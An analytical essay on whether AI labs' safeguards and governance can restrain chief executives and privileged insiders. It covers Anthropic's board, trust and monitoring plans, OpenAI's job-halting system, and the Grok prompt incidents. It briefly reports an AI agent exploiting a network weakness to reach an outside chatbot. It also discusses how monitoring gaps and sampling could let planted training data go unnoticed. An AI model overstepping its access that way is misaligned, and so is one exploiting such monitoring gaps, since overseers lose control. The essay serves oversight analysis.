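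Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended offline monitoring, which reviews activity after it happens, to most other internal uses of its frontier models as agents. It also describes new controls to stop employees "accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations". These controls may not stop someone who weakens the mitigations on purpose and has the authority to do so.

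When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. Some exceptions therefore existed at activation, which is normal for a programme of more than 100 new controls. Anthropic did not say how many there were, who held them or who had approved them.

### Eleven months without filters

One of Anthropic's exceptions applied to far more people than intended. The company disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Contractors on these platforms talk to models and rate the answers, which the company uses in training. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models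 with these safeguards, until April 2026.

About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out the people Anthropic worries about. Anthropic thought a malicious person could probably have got hired, for instance to probe models for weaknesses.

The cause was a software flag intended only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so flagged traffic never reached the systems that normally review it, which is why the gap could go unnoticed for so long. Logs would have provided evidence of any misuse. Without them, the exception could be investigated only by going back to the raw transcripts.

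Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that a person had sent during the period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams working on the same infrastructure, 378 were deliberate tests of the safeguards, and 62 were neither. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful purposes.

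The largest group, 757 transcripts, came from inside the company, and The Next Web does not mention staff reading any of them. Most were probably legitimate research, and it's reasonable to start with strangers when looking for bad actors. But a review that clears transcripts because they came from "our own team" would also clear an executive who had misused the platform.

None of this is evidence of misconduct by leaders, but it suggests that an unauthorised exception could last a long time. The 133 million exchanges that the company did not notice over eleven months come to roughly 400,000 a day. One person holding 50 unlogged conversations a day would have added about one for every 8,000 of those.

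Anthropic likewise wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other such problems existed. It also raised its February estimate of the risk from its models from very low to low, because the February report had not considered the feedback platforms. In April 2026, an outside tip revealed a separate incident in which a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models and used the models outside their assigned work. The route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic shut off access to that model within 90 minutes of learning about it.

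Publishing all this counts in the company's favour. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he would have expected mistakes at least this bad, but not that Anthropic would admit to all of them. He notes that this credit depends on Anthropic not leaving out the worst.

### OpenAI's halt order

Approval rules restrict what can be started, but OpenAI has also published a control for stopping work under way. *Control Room* presents a central system that tracks research jobs across the company's infrastructure and halts a model's output within 35 seconds "of a decision to intervene". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, sets out the wider scheme of safeguards from training to public release.

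According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a problem, it can raise an alert or pause the job itself by sending the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time that job asks for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses. The pause can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the system briefly stores earlier permissions.

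So a machine can give the order without anyone's approval. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), written in August, is the more informative document on the role of people. If monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, those teams "are expected to pause the activity". OpenAI mentions no executive in this procedure, either to approve the pause or to veto it. "Expected" is softer than "must", but the default is the right one, because uncertainty leads to a pause without anyone having to argue for it first.

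An order to halt a job looks difficult to refuse, at least by technical means. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the system denies all requests for output until service returns, so a chief executive could not keep a job running by disabling Control Room. The halt also works in the layer that runs the models, so it does not depend on researchers building an off switch into their own programs, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

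The power to lift an order matters most for leaders. Neither news report explains who holds it, though both are short and may have left it out. A chief executive has little to gain from stopping a job improperly, but possibly a lot to gain from restarting one or persuading the teams that an alarm was false. Requiring two-party approval for a restart, with one approver outside the executive's command, would help this system more than reducing the 35-second time further.

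On 20 September 2026, an AI agent working on a training task used a weakness in OpenAI's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. The 35-second figure covers only the time after a person or monitor has made the decision. Most of the delay in September came before that point or in carrying out the decision without a quick switch.

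The halt order also reaches only jobs that request output from OpenAI's systems. It would not stop a copy of the weights running on private machines, so it depends on access controls having already prevented such a copy. OpenAI is stricter about ordinary use by staff. According to the same Japanese report, its classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons run for employees in the same configuration as for the public. If that holds for everyone at the company, a leader has fewer internal exceptions to use.

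### Grok and the word "employees"

xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, has had to make a public promise about internal approval straight after a failure. On 14 May 2025 its chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies to unrelated posts on X, the social network Musk also owned. In a statement on X the next day, the company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had got around the existing review of prompt changes.

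xAI said it would add checks to ensure that "xAI employees can't modify the prompt without review". It would also publish Grok's prompts and set up a team to watch its answers around the clock. It did not name the person responsible. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa himself, which led many people to suspect him, but no public evidence shows that he made or ordered the change.

"Employees" could reasonably be read to include or exclude Musk. As chief executive he probably counted as one, but he was also the founder and dominant owner, and companies that promise to control their employees after an embarrassing incident usually mean the people who work for the owner. xAI had no obvious reason to clarify which it meant.

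Deciding whether the word covers Musk would not settle much. If it did, his edit would need a review, but every likely reviewer worked for him. An engineer could also make the change on his instruction and have a colleague review it without breaking the promise. The statement's other key word, "unauthorised", is also unclear, because it is hard to say whose authorisation a controlling owner would lack.

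In February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, that Musk had not been involved, and that the company had reversed it when people complained. By this account, a single employee could change what Grok said about the company's owner.

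Publication is therefore the most valuable part of the May promise. Anyone can read a published prompt and spot an offending line, whether a junior engineer or the owner wrote it. This protection works only to the extent that the published prompt matches the one in use, which outsiders can check only roughly, by getting the chatbot to reveal its instructions.

It also covers only the prompt. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that the model sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on contested subjects, such as the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour but found no instruction for it in the prompt he could extract. He guessed that it arose because Grok could identify xAI as its builder and Musk as xAI's owner, and that it was probably unintended.

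xAI's explanation was close to his. The company said that Grok, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and so looked up what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. This is plausible, and nothing known about the case contradicts it. Yet a model that somebody had deliberately trained to defer to its owner might have behaved in the same way, and a rule about editing prompts would not have caught that.

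xAI's remedy was a new line in the prompt, telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Under the May promise, two people could take that line out again.

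## Who appoints the enforcers and who can change the rules

A single founder dominates xAI, so nobody there is well placed to refuse him. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have people above the chief executive, at least on paper. At those companies, whether a rule binds the chief executive depends on who chose the people enforcing it, who can dismiss them and who can rewrite the rule.

### What Anthropic's chief executive can decide

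Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains most of the company's published answers. The table follows version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Risk Reports are the company's periodic public assessments of the danger its models pose, and LTBT stands for the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

| Decision | Who must agree | Who only hears of it or advises |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary Risk Report, and the training or release plans that rest on it | Chief executive and RSO | Board and LTBT, afterwards |
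| A Risk Report whose case depends heavily on comparison with rivals | Chief executive, RSO, Board and LTBT | Nobody further |
| A change to the RSP | Chief executive and RSO propose it; the Board approves it | LTBT |
| The choice of outside reviewers for a Risk Report | Anthropic and the LTBT | Board |
| A change to a security practice described in a Risk Report | No approval specified | The public, if the change is noteworthy |
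| Hiring or dismissing the RSO | No rule given | No rule given |
| Hiring or dismissing the head of security | No rule given | No rule given |

Anthropic requires extra approvals for comparisons with rivals because it expects to need to argue that its own model adds little danger when competitors release dangerous models anyway. This argument could justify almost any release if competitors were careless enough, so the extra approvals make sense. But someone must first judge whether the comparison plays a "major role" in the decision. The RSO would most naturally do this, since the RSO's duties include interpreting and applying the policy, and the RSO already shares the power to approve ordinary reports. The directors and trustees could at least disagree afterwards, because they receive every report along with the staff's comments on it.

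The chief executive needs the Board's consent to change the RSP, but the RSP requires none of these approvals for changes to the rules on who may open the model weights. Those rules appear in the Risk Reports, and Anthropic may depart from them as long as it reports noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. Since reports come out every three to six months, a weaker approval rule could be in effect for up to six months before Anthropic had to disclose it, in a document that the chief executive and the RSO approve. Anthropic adds that it should make a strong attempt to stop lasting changes from significantly raising the risk, but this does not cover temporary ones.

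The RSO comes closest to being an enforcer inside the company. This person approves decisions to train or release models, reviews major contracts, checks that the policy has enough resources and receives complaints. Final approval belongs to the chief executive and the RSO together, so apparently either can refuse, but Anthropic gives no procedure for a disagreement between them. It describes the RSO only as "a designated member of staff" and does not state who designates them. If the chief executive does, the RSO's refusal can delay a decision but not prevent it.

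According to AI Productivity, a news-summary site, Jared Kaplan took over from Sam McCandlish as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in 2024. Both are co-founders of the company. A chief executive would find it harder to dismiss a co-founder than a hired compliance officer, and a co-founder has more standing to contradict the chief executive. But a co-founder in this role is also one of the senior leaders whom the controls ought to cover, and people who started a company together may not scrutinise each other as closely as strangers would.

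The head of security is probably the more important post for access to weights, and the RSP has no rules about it. In October 2024, Anthropic proposed an Executive Risk Council, "sponsored by executive leadership", to oversee its security programmes. Executive sponsorship is ordinary corporate practice, and it helps a security team that needs money or has to overrule a product manager, but it gives the team little support against the sponsoring executives.

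### Complaints about the chief executive

An employee who sees an executive bypass a control can report it, anonymously if they prefer. Under the RSP, staff must have a choice of recipients, including the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint concerns the RSO, at least one recipient must be a member of the Board.

The RSP prevents the RSO from receiving complaints about themselves, but it has no matching rule for the chief executive, perhaps because the chief executive is not a named recipient. Under the published minimum, a complaint about the chief executive could go to the RSO and one other executive, both of whom may work for the person accused. Recipients who depend on the accused for their jobs have nearly as much reason to be lenient as the accused would.

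Staff may have better ways to report problems than the RSP guarantees. In March 2026 Anthropic posted an update to its separate Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy that added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

Anthropic also promises the Board a quarterly update on reports of noncompliance, whether or not an investigation substantiated them, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. If everyone follows the procedure, the Board should therefore learn of a complaint about the chief executive within about three months, even if the RSO thought it baseless. That is slow for a complaint that someone has taken a copy of the weights.

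The procedure covers breaches of the RSP. A private copy would probably count as one, because it would depart from the practices Anthropic has described and the company would not have reported the departure. A complaint that the chief executive had obtained an improper but formally approved exception would be harder to bring under the procedure.

### The trust's majority on Anthropic's board

If the Board is the main check on the chief executive, it matters who elects it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, states that the LTBT elects and removes a majority of directors through a special class of stock. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power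 to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the LTBT fills four of the Board's seven seats and the founders fill three.

No founder controls the 50.1% alone. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if most of the founders cannot agree, their special share is voted in the same proportions as the public's shares. While all seven founders remain in the group, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore needs three others to agree with him to direct that vote. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, an economic stake of roughly 1.4% on Lichtenberg's figures. The founders' special share disappears if the group has fewer than three members for 90 days.

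*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees can choose directors and give advice, but they do not approve individual decisions about models. Their right to approve certain Risk Reports comes from the RSP, a voluntary policy, and the Board need only consult them before amending it.

The trust fills four of the Board's seven seats, but it must seek approval for one of them. As 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) relays from the news site TechCrunch, the trust must submit its choice of one "designated" director to the Board's nominating committee. If the committee rejects that choice, or refuses to let the trust remove that director when no misconduct is alleged, the company's employees decide by vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, adds that Daniela Amodei, the company's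 president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. Stock-exchange rules normally require independent members, but they exempt a company whose board another body controls. Anthropic is exempt because of the trust's power over the Board. The trust is meant as a safeguard against the founders, but the exemption it creates allows Amodei, a founder, to sit on the committee that can oppose it.

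In a serious dispute, the trust can count on three seats and the founders on three, and the staff may decide the seventh. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. For example, if the director in the designated seat sided with management and the trust tried to replace them, the committee could refuse and the staff could vote to keep the director, which would give the founders' side four votes.

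An empty seat has a similar effect. When Anthropic filed its statement, one of the trust's seats had been vacant since May, leaving three directors chosen by the trust, the two Amodeis and an investors' representative. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post from before the share sale, the chief executive broke ties on the Board unless he had a conflict of interest. A vote to dismiss him would surely be a conflict, but if all six directors took part, a three–three split would still leave him in office. The trust's directors could dismiss him only if they won over another director or he had to stay away from the meeting. The trustees had the power to fill the seat, which would have been the quickest way to strengthen the check.

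Some of the appointments are more reassuring. In October, the members of the Board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, neither of them a founder or an employee. The trustees elect their own successors for one-year terms, so the chief executive does not reappoint them. But the founders helped choose the original trustees, and Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could protect the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

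Critics have long asked whether shareholders could abolish the powers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an early account by lawyers who knew the arrangement, says that a supermajority of stockholders can amend the trust as a "failsafe" against the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cites this statement and argues that outsiders cannot judge the trust's strength without knowing how large the supermajority must be. In October 2026, loops found no provision in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation for overriding the trust, and inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished.

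The size of the threshold matters more now that the founders have 50.1% of general votes. If their special share counted towards the threshold, they would need about half of everyone else's votes to reach 75% ((75 − 50.1) ÷ 49.9 ≈ 0.50) and about 70% of them to reach 85%. If the special share did not count, the founders would have little more influence over the matter than other large investors.

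The trustees also have a right to advance notice of certain corporate actions, including, according to loops, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. They should therefore learn of a sale or licence of the weights to another company before it happens, and could ask the directors they chose to stop it. A chief executive who privately took a copy of the weights would not be carrying out a corporate transfer and would be unlikely to notify the trustees.

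### OpenAI's committee and its foundation

OpenAI's rules on dangerous capabilities are in its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's RSP. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether it is safe to release, as Stokel-Walker describes. Under the framework's first version, of December 2023, leadership appointed the group's members and could decide without their participation, so that the group could not "filibuster". The board, however, could reverse leadership's decisions. It kept that right in the April 2025 version, which also gave the board's Safety and Security Committee the right to review decisions and demand reports.

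When OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, Altman was a member, so he helped to oversee his own decisions. He left in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had authority over the charity that controlled the business, and both attached conditions to their consent. Under the memorandum with California, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, though it owns about 26% of the shares. The committee, which belongs to the foundation, can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's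 own thresholds.

Delaware's conditions also required the commercial company's directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when dealing with safety and security. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance. The chief executive and the board cannot drop these terms by voting for a new version, as they could with a voluntary policy.

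The committee can therefore stop a release that the chief executive has approved, whereas Anthropic's Board and trustees have no vote under the RSP on an ordinary Risk Report. The committee's power over safety procedures probably extends to access rules, so it could presumably order the company to change a procedure that let executives reach the weights too easily. It would have to learn about the problem first, and a periodic briefing could easily leave out a private exception for a senior leader.

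Many of the foundation directors who use these powers also sit on the commercial board. Altman was on both boards at the time of the reorganisation, so he was one of the people who appoint his own supervisors. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, but that with so many shared directors "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also said it is hard to know how well a company is governed when it need not publish much.

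Kolter, who chairs the committee, serves only on the foundation's board and has no vote on the commercial board. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, who attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. The two directors cannot carry a vote alone, but they can ask questions that a chief executive has no authority to forbid.

### Google DeepMind's parent company

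Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, whose chief executive, Demis Hassabis, reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Alphabet and Google. Google's security staff could enforce access controls on Hassabis as they would on other employees, because he neither hires nor dismisses them.

Google DeepMind's own safety bodies are less independent of its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, than Google's compliance council is. The February 2025 version of the laboratory's Frontier Safety Framework gives three examples of bodies that might review its plans when a model nears a dangerous capability: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google council. In April 2025 the laboratory described the AGI Safety Council as led by Shane Legg, who co-founded the laboratory with Hassabis, and named its chief operating officer as a co-chair of the Responsibility and Safety Council.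 As at Anthropic, a founder had a large part in enforcing the policy. The Google council's review matters most for Hassabis because its members answer to someone else.

DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would have given the laboratory more autonomy from its parent company, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without one. That autonomy might have protected the laboratory's research from commercial pressure, but it would also have removed a superior who can overrule the laboratory's leaders.

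None of this constrains the people at the top of Alphabet. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the shareholder votes, so they can elect the board that supervises Pichai. Brin has also worked directly on Gemini, Google's family of models, since about 2023, without holding a senior executive title. In a 2025 interview on the *All-In* podcast, he recalled finding Gemini on a list of tools that Google barred its engineers from using for coding. He argued with the staff responsible, took the matter to Pichai, and got his way after what seemed to him a surprisingly long time.

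The rule in that story was trivial, and Brin was probably right to want it changed, but the story is a rare public account of a founder running into an internal restriction. The staff held out for a while, and then he went over their heads.

### Altman's dismissal and return

A board's strongest power over a chief executive is dismissal, and OpenAI's board used it on 17 November 2023, when it removed Altman and stated that he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Stokel-Walker recounts that the company announced his return four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

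Altman was formally more constrained than almost any chief executive of a company of OpenAI's size. A non-profit board controlled the business and had no duty to maximise investors' returns, and he had no shareholding that would let him replace it. Four of the six directors voted to remove him. An independent review later concluded that they had acted within their discretion, but that his conduct had not obliged them to dismiss him.

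The board lost because it could not run the company without its employees, who had no vote on the matter. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many had money at stake in a pending sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors, also signed the letter. Of the four, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

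A board's formal power over a chief executive therefore depends on whether enough of the staff and investors will accept its decision. A head of security may likewise have the authority to refuse the chief executive, but will probably know beforehand if the security team, the other executives and the largest investor would all take the chief executive's side. The dismissed directors' fate may also deter later boards, though nobody can measure that effect because a board that decides not to act leaves no public trace.

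Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in a 2024 interview that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, so directors could not tell how well those processes worked. OpenAI's new leadership disputed the implication and pointed to the review's finding that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety or security, had led to the dismissal. Whoever is right, the board depended on the chief executive for much of what it knew about the controls, so it would have needed another way to find a private exception.

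The episode is weaker evidence about access controls than it may seem, because Altman was not trying to take a model and the directors were not enforcing a rule about who could. They gave the staff almost no explanation, which made it easy to see the dismissal as a private quarrel. A board that could show employees a log of the chief executive copying the weights would have a much better chance of keeping their support. Some would leave anyway, but it is hard to imagine 700 people signing a letter for someone caught doing that.

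Altman's dismissal held for four days. Two days after it, he came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate and posted a photograph of himself wearing a visitor's badge. He had lost an employee's ordinary access, at least at the front door. Four days may be enough for a control meant to stop a chief executive from taking something before anyone can intervene, provided the company also revokes the person's logins and knows whether any copies exist. It would not be enough if the returning chief executive could then appoint the people who guard the weights.

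Anthropic's designated director gives a formal role to employees, who decided the outcome at OpenAI in 2023. This may be an improvement, because a ballot lets staff express a view without threatening to destroy the company, and employees who joined Anthropic for its mission might well support the trustees. The ballot also gives a popular chief executive a legitimate way to win. Whichever side the staff support, the trustees would have to explain themselves to them, which OpenAI's directors barely attempted.

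### Whether a policy can bind the people who rewrite it

Critics of voluntary safety policies object that a rule does not bind leaders who can rewrite it. Their clearest example is Anthropic's promise to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with plans for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone.

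Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused alone, careless ones might pull ahead and make the world less safe. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The argument is serious, but to a critic it also confirms the objection, since a promise to pause only matters when rivals are pressing ahead and pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic had also narrowed its security standard in May 2025, days before it first had to meet it.

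OpenAI similarly wrote in its April 2025 framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm that the risk landscape had changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

Anthropic's stock-market listing has made the question more pressing. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, accepts that the filing shows who can pause a release, but urges investors to test whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target. Experts interviewed by the Associated Press for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought the company's legal form left it wide leeway to decide for itself whether it was benefiting society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit is costly.

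Anthropic defends its new policy by pointing to public goals and disclosure, not to rules that are hard to change. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of "ambitious but achievable" goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments, and grades its own progress. Making the goals public is supposed to make teams do difficult work they would otherwise put off for commercial reasons. The company says it will strive not to weaken goals merely because it has failed to reach them. It also publishes every new version of the RSP on or before the day it takes effect, with a record of the changes.

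Some evidence supports this. By April 2026 Anthropic had reported meeting two of its goals, including the launch of a set of ambitious security research projects. Later that month, version 3.2 strengthened outside control by giving the LTBT the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and by formalising its right to regular briefings. A 2023 policy that could not be amended would have none of these provisions. Anthropic published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months, and several of the revisions were not backsliding.

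Public goals constrain a company much better than a person acting in secret, because a company that misses a published target has to explain itself to its staff, customers and critics. A chief executive who wants a private copy of a model would not announce a goal. They would also have no reason to amend the RSP, since an exception that few people know about would be enough, and publishing amendments would not reveal it. Public goals could help indirectly if one of them were to log every request for access to the weights and have someone outside management read the log.

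The critics also confuse the company's freedom to change the rules with the chief executive's. Anthropic can rewrite the RSP, so the RSP cannot bind the company. Its chief executive cannot rewrite it alone, because the Board must approve changes and the trust chooses most of the Board. The RSP therefore does bind him on amendments, though less securely when one of the trust's seats is empty. He still has some control over the agenda, since he and the RSO propose the changes. A Board that wanted a stricter rule might have to press them to propose it, or use its power over the chief executive's job.

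Anthropic could close much of the gap in what its Board must approve by requiring Board approval before anyone weakens the controls on model weights, or hires or dismisses the RSO or the head of security. Listed companies in the United States already have a similar arrangement for their accounts. An audit committee, made up of directors who are not managers, hires the outside auditor and sets up the procedure for complaints about accounting. Anthropic took on that obligation when it listed its shares in November 2026, and it could give its safety and risk committee similar powers over the people who guard the weights.

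## The published recommendation that names the chief executive

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes recommendations for the whole industry, one of which covers chief executives. Once AI can automate AI research, Anthropic writes, a developer will likely need to restrict what its employees and contractors can do with its models, "up to and including the company's CEO".

The wording comes from version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026. That version was probably still in force in mid-November, when Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found nothing newer on the company's policy page than the August risk report. The passage seems to date from the rewrite of February 2026, which introduced the recommendations for the industry. Version 2.2 had nothing like it, and Anthropic's changelog lists no change to it in later versions.

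### Plans and recommendations

Anthropic sets out its response to growing capabilities in a three-column table. The left column lists capabilities that call for stronger protection, the middle summarises what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the right lists what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. The sentence about chief executives is in the right column, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone.

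| Capability | Anthropic's plan | What it recommends about people inside a company | What it expects of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better | Nothing specific, beyond precautions against opportunistic theft of weights | To meet the recommendation, without a guarantee |
| Replacing scarce experts in developing new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and brief policymakers | Nothing specific, beyond preventing unauthorised access to models or changes to them | Not stated |
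| Sabotage by AI systems with sensitive access | Describe the risk and the monitoring in Risk Reports | Compartments and code review, to limit what AI models can sabotage | To meet the recommendation, without a guarantee |
| Automating research in key fields, including AI | Security research, "eyes on everything", alignment assessments, red-teaming and reviewed Risk Reports | Restrict everyone, up to the chief executive | To lead the industry, without a guarantee |

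Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations on known weapons and on sabotage by AI, but on automated research it expects only to do better than its competitors. If no other developer restricts its chief executive, Anthropic could lead the industry on this point while doing very little.

Anthropic also does not single out leaders at any lower level of capability. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) gives some idea why. The company feared that automated research could shift power within and between nations, and thought that more might be at stake than in any of its other threat models. Its example, though, was an authoritarian regime that pulls ahead of the world in AI, not a company executive.

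Another reason, which Anthropic does not give, is that automation would make a chief executive less dependent on staff. In 2023 OpenAI's employees settled who ran the company by threatening to leave. They supported the chief executive, but employees could use the same threat against one. The threat would be much weaker at a company whose models could replace the entire research staff, so formal controls would have to provide the check that staff can provide now.

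### What the recommendation would demand

Anthropic describes an outcome in which even malicious insiders with "maximal levels of access" would gain no significant ability to cause catastrophic harm, then gives some likely ways to achieve it. The company uses "catastrophic harm" only for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. If a chief executive used an unguarded model to seize control of a country, that would presumably count, but spying on a rival firm would not.

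The recommended measures start with an internal usage policy, which sets rules for how staff may use the company's models. Customers already have such rules, but Anthropic wants developers to consider that staff often work with tools that have fewer restrictions than the public products, and that an insider might modify a model without authorisation. To stop people getting around the policy, a developer would use some mix of compartmentalization, which gives each person access to only part of the company's systems, and controls or monitoring.

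The recommendation covers more than two-party approval for the weights does, because it includes misuse of a model on the company's own servers. It names the "most privileged technical employees" as well as the CEO. A chief executive may have great authority but few permissions, and a senior engineer the reverse, so controls that restricted only one of them could be bypassed through the other.

The means are weaker than the result. Anthropic writes "controls and/or monitoring", so a developer could rely on monitoring alone. The listed means don't prevent the chief executive from rewriting the usage policy or granting themselves an exception. A founder who sits on the board and has no job at the company is an "insider" under the result, but not clearly one of the "employees and contractors" whom the means restrict.

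A developer that took the result seriously would have to close these gaps anyway, since rules don't restrain a malicious executive who can rewrite them. It might also have to plan for conspiracies. Anthropic writes of malicious insiders in the plural, and a chief executive with three loyal engineers is much harder to stop than one acting alone.

The company recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that they have achieved the result. It writes that outside bodies should ideally decide whether each argument is good enough, through regulation or, for now, through auditors and standard-setters. Until such bodies exist, developers judge their own arguments, normally with the chief executive taking part.

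### Eyes on everything

Anthropic's own plan for automated research does not mention the chief executive. The goal most likely to affect one is "eyes on everything", a plan to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for concerning behaviour by insiders. Anthropic's safety roadmap (2026) sets a target date of 1 January 2027 for this goal. One stated purpose is to make sure insiders have not manipulated the training of its models, which is how a leader would instil a secret loyalty.

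The published goal leaves open who would receive the alerts. The recipient matters because a system on this scale would raise many false alerts. Suppose the AI reads a million records a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000. That makes 100 false alerts a day, or 36,500 a year, and a single act of misconduct by the chief executive would add one genuine alert to them. Reviewers with that many alerts need quick reasons to dismiss them, and could be tempted to dismiss one because a senior person was involved. If every alert went to a security team that reports to the chief executive, even a correct one might not be escalated.

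Anthropic also does not state who could switch the analysis off, exclude an account from it or decide that a project is not "critical". A chief executive with any of these powers could use it to avoid monitoring. The Board could guard against this if it received every alert about senior leadership and a notice whenever someone narrowed the monitoring.

The published wording is more encouraging on whether leaders are covered. Anthropic writes of "insiders (both human and AI)" and makes no exemption for rank, so the natural reading includes the chief executive. But the wording does not mention leaders, and Anthropic's existing monitoring of AI use had not reached all employees by August. The public roadmap is redacted, so the staff, directors and trustees, who receive the full text, may know more about these points than outsiders.

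Anthropic no longer routinely runs one of its checks, an oversight process that looked for anything in its post-training data (the material used to shape a model's behaviour after its basic training) that was badly out of line with its constitution, the public document that describes how its model Claude should behave. The process covered a representative sample of the data and was part of a goal that Anthropic retired in October 2026. It found nothing that existing reviews were not already catching, and a recent rerun again flagged nothing.

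That is a sensible reason to stop looking for ordinary mistakes. It is weaker evidence about deliberate tampering, because a sample can easily miss a small amount of planted material. If somebody hid 250 examples among ten million and the reviewers drew 10,000 at random, the chance that the sample contained even one of the 250 would be

1 − (1 − 250/10,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.22.

These numbers are invented, but the routine check would have been weakest against the careful insider whom "eyes on everything" should catch. Reading complete records would solve the sampling problem, but the AI reviewer would still have to recognise the insider's actions.

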